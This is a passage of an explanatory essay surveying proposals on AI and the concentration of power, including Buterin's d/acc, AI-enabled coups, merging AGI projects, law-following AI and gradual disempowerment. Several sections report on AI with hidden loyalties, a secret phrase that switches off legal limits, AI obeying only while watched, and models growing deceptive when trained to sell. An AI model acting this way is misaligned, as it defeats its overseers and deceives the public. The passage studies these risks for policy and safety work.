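Their alternative is an "active shield", a network of sensors and robots that would detect and stop attacks, such as one with an engineered virus. Several powers would each run part of the network, and the parts would monitor one another as well as the public. Sensors would encrypt their recordings and reveal only those that matched criteria everyone had agreed on. This is a form of the structured transparency that Bostrom also discussed. If one part attacked somebody without justification, the others would together shut it down.

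Suppose five powers each control a fifth of the shield. Four of them can overpower one that goes rogue. But if three secretly join forces, the other two cannot stop them from taking control of a surveillance system that covers the whole world. The design therefore works only while the powers trust one another enough to run the system together, but not so much that a majority colludes.

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson acknowledge the weaknesses. The other powers can see a robot attack someone, but they may never notice one of them secretly reading the sensors' data. The American record is discouraging. William Binney, a senior official at the National Security Agency, developed a prototype called ThinThread that would have kept people's data encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency dropped it and later used a system without those protections.

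Whoever built a shield first could also use it to dominate everyone else, so each power would have reason to act before its rivals. The shield's proponents have "no simple answer" and acknowledge a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". They defend the idea mainly because they expect automated surveillance and enforcement to arrive anyway. If that is right, several guardians that distrust one another are probably better than one. But the people under the shield would still depend on agreements between governments, and the shield might need sensors in their homes.

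As a much smaller first step, they suggest that any machine that can kill people, such as a military drone, should carry a recorder, and that the public should eventually see the footage, even if governments insist on waiting twenty years. The delay would protect many officials from punishment, but a government that had accepted the principle might later agree to a shorter wait.

Better computer security requires no guardian. On an ordinary computer, a game can often read the user's letters, because programs get far more access than they need. Miller has spent decades designing systems that give each program only the access its task requires. A related approach is to prove mathematically that the most basic software does what its designers specified. Australian researchers did this in 2009 for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The American military later tested seL4 on an unmanned helicopter,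 and hackers who started with control of one part of the onboard computer could not reach the flight controls.

Software like this protects both a dissident's laptop and a power station without anyone having to monitor the users. But its proofs hold only under stated assumptions, and they don't protect against faulty chips or bribed employees.

### Speeding up defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that make defense easier than attack, instead of slowing down or speeding up all technology. He called this approach "d/acc", short for defensive or decentralized acceleration.

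Buterin argued that people are freer where defense is easy. Switzerland's mountains, for example, helped its small self-governing communities keep larger powers out. Where attack is easy, people need a strong protector, and the protector may turn on them. Defensive technology also spares society from deciding who can be trusted with power, since a good lock protects whoever owns it. Developing such technology is, in Assadi's terms, an attempt to create a strong defensive advantage.

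Buterin divided the field into four areas:

| Area | Threat | Examples of defenses |
|---|---|---|
| **Large-scale physical** | War, disaster, loss of supplies | Satellite internet, local solar power |
| **Biological** | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, wastewater testing, faster vaccines |
| **Computer** | Hacking and surveillance | Encryption, secure hardware, verified software |
| **Information** | Lies and manipulation | Community Notes, prediction markets |

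Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X, shows how a defense against lies can work without a central censor. Users write and rate the notes, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. This rule makes it hard for one political side to control which notes appear, but it also leaves many false posts uncorrected because the two sides cannot agree on a note in time.

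Most of these defenses make attacks fail without anyone having to catch and punish the attacker. Suppose each person infected with a virus passes it to three others, and that better ventilation, masks and rapid tests each cut transmission by 40 percent. Each infected person then infects 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.65 others on average, so the outbreak dies out, whether the virus arose naturally or was released deliberately. But if each person would otherwise infect 15 others, as can happen with measles, the same measures only reduce that number to about 3.2, and the virus keeps spreading. Stopping it would require cutting transmission by more than 93 percent.

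Critics object that some attacks have no cheap defense. If an enemy launches 100 nuclear missiles and a country's interceptors stop 90 percent of them, ten still arrive. The enemy can usually add missiles and decoys for less than it costs to intercept them. The homemade nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagines would be even harder to defend against, since it might already be in the city.

Defensive technology can also help attackers. A country with a very good missile shield could strike first without much fear of retaliation, and a group that had secretly vaccinated its members could release a virus. So a defense reduces danger most reliably when potential victims everywhere can get it. Air filters meet this condition fairly well, unlike missile shields.

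Buterin conceded part of this in *d/acc: One Year Later* (January 2025), where he considered what to do if very powerful AI arrived before the defenses were ready. He would start by making companies and users legally liable for harm. If that were not enough, governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, signed a permission every week. These bodies could not let some of the chips run without letting all of them run.

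This plan brings back an enforcer but limits its power in an unusual way. The three bodies could not switch off one country's chips while leaving another's running, which removes much of the opportunity for favoritism. But any one of them could stop all the chips by refusing to sign, so a single body could make demands by threatening to shut down the world's AI industry. The plan also fails if a country can make chips without the lock.

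### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that people can be free without a strong state. They define liberty much as Pettit does, as freedom from other people's dominance, and argue that a weak state leaves people exposed to violence and oppressive customs. Among the Tiv of Nigeria, anyone who gained too much power risked being accused of witchcraft. This prevented chiefs from becoming kings, but it also left ordinary people vulnerable to their neighbors' suspicions.

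Liberty survives only in a "corridor" between a state too weak to enforce laws and one too strong for society to restrain. If officials gain new powers, citizens have to organize better to keep up, and stronger citizens can safely let the state do more. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. This race can protect freedom, and Athens kept it going partly through ostracism, a vote that let citizens banish a feared politician for ten years.

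*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, applies this idea to AI and argues that AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. AGI could give a government inescapable surveillance and automated officials that never refuse an order. It could also spread so quickly among companies and private groups that the government could no longer enforce laws or collect taxes, and people would stop seeing the government as legitimate.

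A court that can hear 1,000 appeals a year illustrates both dangers. If AI helps citizens file 100,000, most people will wait decades for a hearing, and some may turn to private enforcers. If the court replaces its judges with software, it can decide every case in a day, but whoever controls the software can change thousands of verdicts at once. Bullock, Hammond and Krier favor mixed systems, in which government adopts AI quickly enough to keep working but people still oversee the decisions. In this court, software might sort the cases and draft rulings, while a judge remained responsible for each ruling. But a judge approving 400 rulings a day will not read them carefully, so the court would also need more judges.

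The corridor is a useful warning against weakening the state indiscriminately, but it gives little practical guidance. Nobody can measure how wide it is, and a country may not find out that it has left the corridor until elections or courts stop working. The theory also depends on citizens being able to push back. If they lose the bargaining power that their work and military service gave them, the state could gain a permanent advantage over them. Foreign rivalry makes this more likely, because a government can always say that it needs its new powers to keep up with another country.

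### AI agents that bargain for their users

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which Krier wrote in a personal capacity while working on policy at Google DeepMind, also proposes a way to strengthen citizens' side of the corridor. Everyone would have an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people harmed by pollution could strike a deal with the polluter if bargaining cost nothing. In practice, finding everyone affected and agreeing on and enforcing terms usually costs more than the deal is worth, so governments make rules instead.

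One of Krier's examples is a diesel truck driver who wants to use a residential street. Suppose 20 households live there and each would put up with one trip for 50 cents, so the trip does $10 worth of harm. Going around would cost the driver $15. A ban would make the driver spend $15 to avoid $10 of harm. If the households have a right to clean air, their agents can instead sell passage for $12, leaving the driver $3 better off and the households $2 better off in total. If going around costs only $6, the driver will do that rather than pay the households at least $10.

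People could do this today, but if each household spent a dollar's worth of time haggling, the talks would cost $20 to gain $5. If an agent could haggle for each household for a cent, they would cost 20 cents. Automatic escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised, could replace a lawsuit, and drivers who cheated would lose their reputation. In an emergency, agents could waive the fee.

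Deals that require everyone's consent are harder. Krier worries that one homeowner might demand an absurd sum from a developer, and suggests that owners join a club in which each privately states the lowest payment they would accept. Everyone then receives the same price, so Krier thinks nobody would gain by exaggerating, but the owner with the highest minimum could. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay up to $50,000 each. The common price has to be at least $30,000 to satisfy all three. If the third owner claims to need $45,000, the price rises to $45,000 and the deal still goes through.

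The club could fix a price in advance, so that owners have no reason to lie. But at $25,000 the third owner would refuse and the deal would collapse, although everyone could have gained from it. Krier's other remedy is to tax owners on whatever value they claim, so that exaggerating raises their tax bill, but somebody would need the power to collect that tax from people who never agreed to it.

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect AI agents to make searching, negotiating and contracting much easier, but warn that everyone can end up worse off even when each person has good reason to use an agent. Suppose, for example, that 100 people each apply for five of 100 jobs, so each employer receives five applications on average. If agents make applying effortless and everyone applies for every job, each employer receives 100. Nobody has a better chance of being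 hired, and employers have much more to read.

Agents also have to know what their users want. Shahidi and colleagues think this is easier when the user is selling a house, and mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, than when the user is buying one, and cares about schools, noise, light and dozens of other things. Political preferences are probably more like the buyer's. People often find out what they think by arguing with others, so an agent that handled every local dispute might save them time but make them worse at governing themselves.

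### Bargaining from unequal positions

In the truck example, the truck takes the same route whoever has the initial right. If the driver had the right to use the street, the households would pay up to $10 to keep the truck out, which would be enough if the detour cost $6 but not if it cost $15. The initial right affects only who would pay whom. When one side is poor, however, it can also determine the outcome.

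Suppose a company would gain $50 a month from reading an employee's private messages. The employee would not give up her privacy for less than $200 a month, but after rent and food she has only $30 to spare. If the law gives her the right to privacy, the company offers at most $50, she refuses, and her messages stay private. If the law gives the company the right to read them, she can offer at most $30, so the company keeps reading. The agents bargain perfectly in both cases, but in the second she is unfree by Pettit's test, and also by Berlin's if the company punishes her for what she writes.

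More money would only partly solve this. If she could spare $100, she might buy her privacy for $75 a month, but the company could raise the price or refuse to renew at any time. A union of employees' agents could threaten a mass resignation, and Krier rightly thinks easier coordination would help people form such coalitions. But the threat works only if the company needs its workers or they have somewhere better to go.

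Voluntary deals can also take privacy from people who never wanted to sell it. Krier suggests that a health insurer could offer a discount to customers whose agents share their eating habits and discourage them from buying sugary food. Suppose three customers will cost the insurer $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000 a year, and it charges each $2,000 because it cannot tell them apart. The healthiest customer shares their data and pays $1,000. The other two now cost $2,500 on average, so the insurer charges them that, and the middle customer shares too. The last customer pays $3,000 even without sharing, because refusing now reveals that they cost the most to insure. This is a race to the bottom among customers, and a law against asking for the data would stop it.

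Krier accepts that some decisions should depend on equal votes instead of money, and that making bargaining easier does not solve what Acemoglu calls the "political Coase theorem" problem. People with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later, which is why nineteenth-century elites had to offer the vote and not just money. Even an agent that negotiates an excellent contract with a government cannot make the government honor it.

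These proposals have had little testing so far. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment, partly inspired by Krier's essay, in which agents introduce people at an event, propose dinners and help negotiate community decisions. The experiment could show whether agents represent their users well, but a guest who dislikes a dinner plan can leave, which is not so easy for a tenant dealing with a landlord or a citizen dealing with the police.

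Another difficulty is that the company supplying an agent may have its own interests. Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) that agents controlled by large technology companies would probably increase surveillance and make it harder for users to switch. They want people to have access to capable models and computing power that the platforms do not own, and they want common standards that let different agents work together. Otherwise, a company whose agents negotiated for a hundred million people could influence all their deals with one software update.

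Even independent agents might be hard to control as a group. Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025) quotes a paper by Nenad Tomašev, Krier and others arguing that general intelligence could first emerge from many specialized agents working together, and that safety researchers have focused too much on single systems. If so, testing each person's agent separately would not be enough to show that a market of them was safe.

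These proposals all assume that no single company or government controls the best AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centers and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties both within and across those countries. A company or government that expected to win the AI race outright would have strong reasons to reject these measures.

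## Racing to win and the risk of a seizure of power (2024 to 2026)

Spreading advanced AI among many companies and countries makes sense only if nobody urgently needs to win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that free countries need to win. But if one did, its own citizens might be unable to restrain whoever controlled the winning system.

### Why a lead might be decisive

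In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) to give its owner complete military dominance. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

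Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, about the same as the gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War. If AI only tripled the speed, the same lead would equal six years, which would help but might not be decisive. Armies would also need time to build the new weapons, and they could face a rival with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have. Aschenbrenner expects automated factories to solve the production problem, and better sensors and missile defenses to overcome even a nuclear arsenal. Much of his argument depends on these two predictions, which nobody can test yet.

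Bostrom calls a lead sufficient for "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes this definition and notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the milder phrase "robust military superiority".

A small lead does not normally grow by itself. If two economies both grow at 3 percent a year and one is a year ahead, it stays 3 percent richer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy model in which growth keeps accelerating, so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²). An economy that is one unit of time ahead of its rival is then e^(2t + 1) times as large, or about 20 times at *t* = 1 and 150 times at *t* = 2, even though both are on the same path. Nobody knows whether AI would make growth follow such a curve.

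Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its AI was under control, but a country two months ahead could not. He doubts that a treaty could provide this time, because a country that cheated might pull permanently ahead within months. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s were more stable because they left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would not have won a war. He proposes that, once the United States is clearly winning, it offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

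This plan needs a long lead, but Chinese developers are only months behind. By Aschenbrenner's own reasoning, a race that close leaves almost no time for caution.

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous race more likely. Each government then has a reason to take emergency measures, which the other sees as proof of hostile intent. Aschenbrenner may still be right about the technology, but following his advice could create some of the conditions he uses to justify it.

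### Why a state project follows

In *The Project*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. It could do this without nationalizing the companies, which might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon under contract, as Boeing does. He thinks only the government could protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, from Chinese spies.

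He also thinks no private chief executive should have so much power, because one who did might be able to overthrow the government. He writes that AI companies' own arrangements for restraining their leaders collapsed at their first test. He is apparently referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days. The American government, by contrast, has courts, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders.

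*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that this would follow if AGI were a single, all-powerful oracle and army. If AGI is more like "intelligence on tap", thousands of industries will combine it with their own tools and knowledge. A government can then keep its military uses of AI secret without controlling the whole AI industry, just as an air force can buy electricity without owning every power station.

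Aschenbrenner's trust in government depends on people being able to refuse orders. Yet he says in a footnote that a chief executive could carry out a coup without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. AI could replace most soldiers too. He warns that a dictator's robot army would be perfectly obedient, but an American president's would be too if engineers built it the same way. Small Wars Journal (2026) restates the case for winning the race but warns that authoritarianism becomes more likely when national security coincides with easy collection of citizens' data.

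### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how heads of state, military officers or company executives might use AI to take over a country. It focuses on three dangers: AI that is loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to remove the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, but a KGB special forces unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Machines that obeyed only their commander would not have refused. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build AI that will not help anyone seize power, even when senior leaders order it. They also want governments to divide control of military AI so that no single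 official commands enough of it to stage a coup.

AI could also appear to serve a whole government while secretly serving one person, such as an executive at the company that trained it. Conspirators used to have to recruit people one at a time, and any recruit might refuse or inform on the rest. If each person in a plot has a 5 percent chance of informing, a plot that needs 100 people has less than a 1 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs three engineers has an 86 percent chance.

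The proposed safeguards are strict internal security, so that a few insiders cannot secretly alter a system, and outside inspections of how developers trained it. If each inspection team has a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of four teams will find it, provided their methods are different enough. Such inspections would require companies to be far more open. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* (2026), Davidson told Selcuk Gultasli that companies do not share full details of their training methods or safety tests.

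Exclusive access would help conspirators even if the AI had no special loyalty to them. A group planning a coup once needed many skilled people, who could refuse, and its opponents could hire equally skilled people. A few insiders with the only copies of a much stronger system would face neither obstacle. The report therefore recommends giving several independent bodies access to advanced AI, so that a legislature, for example, could use it to scrutinize the executive.

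Guarding against a seizure of power can conflict with other kinds of safety. Davidson gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company had reportedly held back from wide release because it was so good at hacking. Restricting a system like that keeps it from criminals but leaves it in the hands of a small group.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether it would be a good idea to merge the Western companies' efforts, roughly as Aschenbrenner expects will happen.

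A merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies, and in the 2013 race model fewer teams usually meant less danger. Each extra project is also another chance for somebody to lose control of an AI system. If each project had an independent 5 percent risk of this, three projects would have a combined risk of about 14 percent. But Forethought thinks the gain from merging might be modest, because regulation could also slow the companies down, and rivals sometimes compete to look safer or expose each other's mistakes.

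The effect of a single government AI project on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips could give the United States a longer lead, but China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. A large government project might also be slower and less inventive. If politicians had created it to beat China, they might find it hard to justify a pause, even if the lead left time for one.

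Merging the projects could improve security, since there would be fewer systems to protect and the government could help protect them. But a single project would also attract more determined attacks. Forethought suspects that merging would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to steal the weights and would have even more reason to try. The government could also help separate companies improve their security without a merger.

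Merging rival projects into one would make independent oversight harder. Engineers at rival companies are among the few outsiders who could recognize a hidden loyalty, and they have a commercial reason to expose one. A single project would have no Western rivals to watch it. It would also have no competitive need to sell its best systems, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products or lose its customers. The project would work more closely with the White House than any one of several projects could. Laws could require it to share its technology, but the project or its political allies might later get rid of those laws.

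Slowing the race and dividing power therefore require different policies. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though Forethought is very uncertain about this. That judgment depends heavily on the estimated chance that AI will escape human control, which Forethought puts below 10 percent.

Suppose a merger would cut the risk of losing control by a third but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a coup. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 6 percent would expect the merger to lower it by 2 points, and someone who puts it at 30 percent would expect a drop of 10 points. If they think both outcomes are equally bad, the first person should oppose the merger and the second should support it, even though they agree about its effects.

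Forethought also describes some compromises. A central project could train the basic models and test their safety, while private companies adapted and sold them. Or several companies could stay separate but need a central body's permission to train a much more capable system. The leading company might also have to sell rivals an older model, trained with a tenth of the effective computing power, so that nobody fell too far behind. All of these rules need an enforcer, and Forethought asks what would stop a central project from ignoring its limits once it became very powerful.

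*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features to reduce the risks if the US government centralizes development. William MacAskill's January 2026 note for Forethought tentatively favors an international project and includes a draft treaty for one. Such a project could stop one country's leader from controlling everything, but people would still depend on the member governments' willingness to restrain one another.

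Davidson told Gultasli that democracies should develop advanced AI before authoritarian states do, but should also prepare an agreement with China for a coordinated pause. He expects one major project in China and a few in the United States. America's allies could demand guaranteed access in return for their support, and perhaps a "kill switch" that would let them disable the data centers if Washington cut them off. This would protect allied countries from dependence on the United States, but it would protect Americans less, because an allied government might not want to risk its own access by intervening in American politics.

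### Would superintelligence end liberal democracy by default?

A more pessimistic argument, made in 2026, is that superintelligence would by default end liberal democracy, even if a democracy built it and it did exactly what its owners wanted. If the head of a government AI program decided to seize power, the AI could defeat the army if the president sent it in, and the program's leaders could ignore an order from Congress to hand over control.

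The argument has four premises, the last two of them mostly implicit. Its conclusion depends on all four.

| Premise | If several actors have similar systems | If AI refuses unlawful orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Liberal democracy needs a balance of power** | Still holds | Still holds |
| **Whoever controls superintelligence can defeat all opposition** | Fails unless the others join in or fall behind | Fails if defeating the opposition would be illegal |
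| **One person or small group controls it** | Fails | Still holds, and the group may also decide what the AI refuses |
| **The AI obeys even when told to seize power** | Still holds | Fails |

Having several similarly powerful systems protects against a coup only if no new generation can overpower all the copies of the previous one. If other people run 30 old systems, they can resist a new one that is as powerful as ten of them, but not one as powerful as 100. The systems must also belong to people who will resist a coup, and five companies that all depend on the same president for contracts may resist little better than one.

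AI that refuses unlawful orders could protect people even if one system was far ahead. But whoever trains it could remove the refusal, or define "unlawful" to suit themselves. The public could try to prevent this by requiring open, audited training before anyone became too powerful to regulate. Making the refusal impossible to remove would also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake in it.

Some people reply that the scientists who built the atomic bomb did not seize power. This is only mildly reassuring, because J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the bomb, would have needed aircrews to drop it and thousands of willing people to govern afterwards. They also reply that officials would take control of an AI program before it became strong enough to defy them. That is plausible, but it could leave the president in charge of the same AI.

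A well-meaning program head might also hand over control voluntarily. Citizens would then keep their elections and rights, so they might lose no freedom by Berlin's definition. But they would have been unfree by Pettit's definition while that person held control, because they kept their rights only through that person's goodwill. The pessimistic argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about domination than as a prediction that someone will establish a dictatorship.

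### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents, which can carry out computer tasks as well as human experts, should be loyal to their users only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and worry most about governments using them.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses a hypothetical from a US Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders a Navy special forces team to kill a political rival. The soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse and could be punished for obeying, but AI agents have no innate fear of prison. They could also commit less obvious abuses, such as choosing political opponents for tax audits without leaving a record of the reason. Lawsuits afterwards often cannot help, because American law gives the government and its officials broad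 immunity.

The law imposes duties on people and organizations, but not on software. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would make AI agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily rights. Congress could refuse to fund the government's AI agents until officials had shown, by a specified test, that the agents followed the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan take no firm position on requiring this of private companies, because police and courts can usually deal with private lawbreakers. That reason would not apply to a company whose AI was strong enough to defeat the police.

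O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan prefer the law to a company's own ethical rules because elected governments make it and courts interpret it in public. Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code, but current AI systems can read and discuss laws directly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) stresses that tests must check whether AI upholds legal rules, not only whether it can perform legal tasks.

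Such tests may be unreliable. Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an AI system could fake compliance by obeying the law only while somebody is watching. An insider might also add a secret phrase that switches off the system's legal limits, which would recreate the problem of hidden loyalties.

Even an honest system needs a way to decide what the law requires. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open how it should handle uncertainty, and whether such a legal requirement would interfere with the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If the system simply accepted the president's interpretation, it would offer little protection against the president.

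An American dispute over surveillance shows why it matters whose interpretation of the law an AI follows. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some communications without warrants, with the support of a Justice Department lawyer. In March 2004, other department lawyers concluded that part of the program was unlawful, and the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to approve it. Bush renewed it anyway, then agreed to changes when Comey and the head of the FBI were ready to resign. AI trained to accept the White House's interpretation would have continued the interceptions without objecting. AI that followed its own interpretation might have stopped them, but it could also block an elected government's lawful decisions.

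A threshold would not avoid this problem. If the AI refuses only orders that it is at least 90 percent sure are illegal, a clever legal memo could create enough doubt to get it to carry out many abuses. If it refuses any order with more than a 10 percent chance of being illegal, much ordinary government work could stop, because the law is often unclear. It might be better for the AI to follow settled court decisions. Before doing anything legally doubtful that would seriously harm someone or be hard to undo, it would ask a judge who is independent of the government giving the orders. The courts would need enough staff to answer quickly. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal system will adapt to superintelligence on its own.

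Law-following AI would also protect people only as well as the law does. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament's approval. AI agents that treated the act as valid would have enforced whatever that government decreed. The police had already arrested many Communist deputies, and Nazi stormtroopers were in the chamber during the vote, so a more careful system might have doubted that the act was valid. It would then have had to decide for itself whether Germany still had a lawful government.

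## Could people lose influence without a coup? (2025 to 2026)

Law-following AI and divided control of the strongest systems could stop somebody from seizing power. They would do much less to prevent a slower change, in which companies and governments replace people with AI until people have little influence over either. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues published in January 2025, examines this possibility in detail. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

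The paper's central idea is that people influence large institutions both deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and simply by being necessary, since a government that starved its workers and soldiers would soon have neither. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI could do the work and the fighting, people would have only their deliberate choices left, and those might count for less.

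In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib say they think this underestimates liberal institutions. They compare such forecasts to those of Karl Marx, who saw real pressure towards low wages and concentrated wealth but did not foresee how voters and markets would respond. But the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that Western governments built welfare states because they feared socialist revolution and because industry needed its workers. Advanced AI could remove both reasons, which would make the comparison with Marx less reassuring, although Carvalho is describing a worst case, not the most likely one.

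### Work and wages

The economy mostly serves people because people do most of the work and most of the buying. In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. If AI can do those too, people may no longer earn the money to buy things.

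*Gradual Disempowerment* gives several reasons why firms might switch quickly from human workers to AI. They can copy a trained AI system much faster than they can train a person. Minimum wage and workplace safety rules apply to people but not to software. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to have soon, which leaves firms with fewer people to hire. A firm that kept strict human oversight of its decisions would be slower than its rivals and might not survive.

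Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, imagine a large company replacing its staff with AI. It first stops hiring junior staff, because AI does their work for much less money. It later uses a recession as an excuse to lay off the junior staff it still has, and then their managers. In the last stage, which Drago and Laine call their most speculative, the board decides that even the chief executive is slowing the company down.

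Carvalho adds that people might become less capable as AI improves. In 2023, Google DeepMind's programming system went from matching the median competitor in coding contests to beating 85 percent of competitors. A student who reads this may decide not to learn to code. If enough students do the same, the next generation will be worse at coding, and the same system might beat 95 percent of them without improving. But AI can also make people more capable. Carvalho describes how Go players studied the moves of the AI that had beaten them, and how in 2023 one of these players beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses.

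Goldstein and Salib doubt that human work has to lose its value, even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can spend an hour either designing medicines, which earns its owner $1,000, or checking four tax returns, while a person can check only one. Each return the AI checks costs its owner $250 in lost income, so it makes sense to hire a person for anything less. But if AI becomes so plentiful that another system would earn only $4 an hour elsewhere, a person can charge no more than $1 per return.

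Wages could rise while AI is scarce and collapse once it is plentiful. Goldstein and Salib accept that wages could also fall if AI and people needed the same scarce resources. In the bleakest version of gradual disempowerment, data center operators outbid people for land and energy, and many people in a very rich economy cannot afford necessities.

Some customers will always prefer a human, and many parents would probably want human teachers for their children. Drago and Laine reply that a government would have less reason to pay for schools if educated workers no longer produced its tax revenue. Parents could still vote to fund schools, so the outcome depends largely on whether the government has to listen to them.

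### Culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* treats culture as a contest between ideas, stories and habits that spread from person to person. The harm they could do has always been limited, because an idea that ruined every community that adopted it would run out of people to spread it. AI systems that write and recommend material could keep spreading such an idea without people.

A mostly harmless early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. Models from other companies would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

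Goldstein and Salib put some hope in democratic debate, because people who want to persuade others must talk to them and risk changing their own minds. They say this leads to progress if open exchange favors true ideas over ones that merely spread well. Persuasive AI could make that condition harder to meet. For example, when El and Zou trained language models to compete for simulated customers, the models became more deceptive as they sold more.

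AI could also take over much of the work of government. Politicians might still hold every office but rely on AI for advice on which laws to propose, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens might then find the law too complicated to use or criticize without AI of their own.

Each loss can speed up the others. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and use their influence to replace more people. Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. A government that protects people from manipulative AI gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help them restrain it, but would also give more power to anyone who could manipulate public opinion.

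This chain of causes is plausible, but there is little evidence yet about how strong each link is. Losses can also provoke resistance. If AI put millions of people out of work, many would vote for politicians who promised to restrict it. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring the process, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes.

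### Taxing the owners of AI

Goldstein and Salib expect voters to respond to falling wages with taxes and redistribution, because voters do not want to starve. If AI displaced most workers, the people demanding help would be a majority rather than a small, poor minority.

Suppose the owners of AI earn 90 of every 100 units of income and everyone else earns 10. The government taxes the owners at 50 percent, which raises 45, and gives the money to everyone else. The table compares this with a country where everyone else owns half the AI.

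| | Income of the original owners | Income of everyone else | Amount of everyone else's income that comes from the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No tax** | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| **50 percent tax on AI owners** | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| **Everyone else owns half of the AI, no tax** | 45 | 55 | 0 |

With the tax, ordinary people have 55 of every 100 units to spend, so companies have good reason to keep growing coffee and building houses for them. This is a strong answer to the fear that markets would stop serving people. A single company's taxes help to pay these customers, but it still gains by selling to them because its tax bill would be much the same if it refused.

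The tax leaves open who controls the state. If everyone except the owners went on strike, output would fall by 10 and the government would lose no revenue, because it taxes only the owners. If the owners switched off their AI, output would fall by 90 and the government would lose all 45 of its revenue. Carvalho expects that governments will have to negotiate with AI companies for revenue, which would give the companies influence over how governments spend it.

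The government could cut most people's income by 82 percent if it stopped one payment. Even if it never did, people would already be less free by Pettit's test unless courts and elections reliably controlled that decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that redistribution protects people from the market by making them depend on the state.

People would be more secure if they owned the AI. In the bottom row of the table, they have the same income, but a government would have to seize their property to take it away. Goldstein and Salib think redistribution would lead to wider ownership, and the state would then depend on a much larger group of taxpayers.

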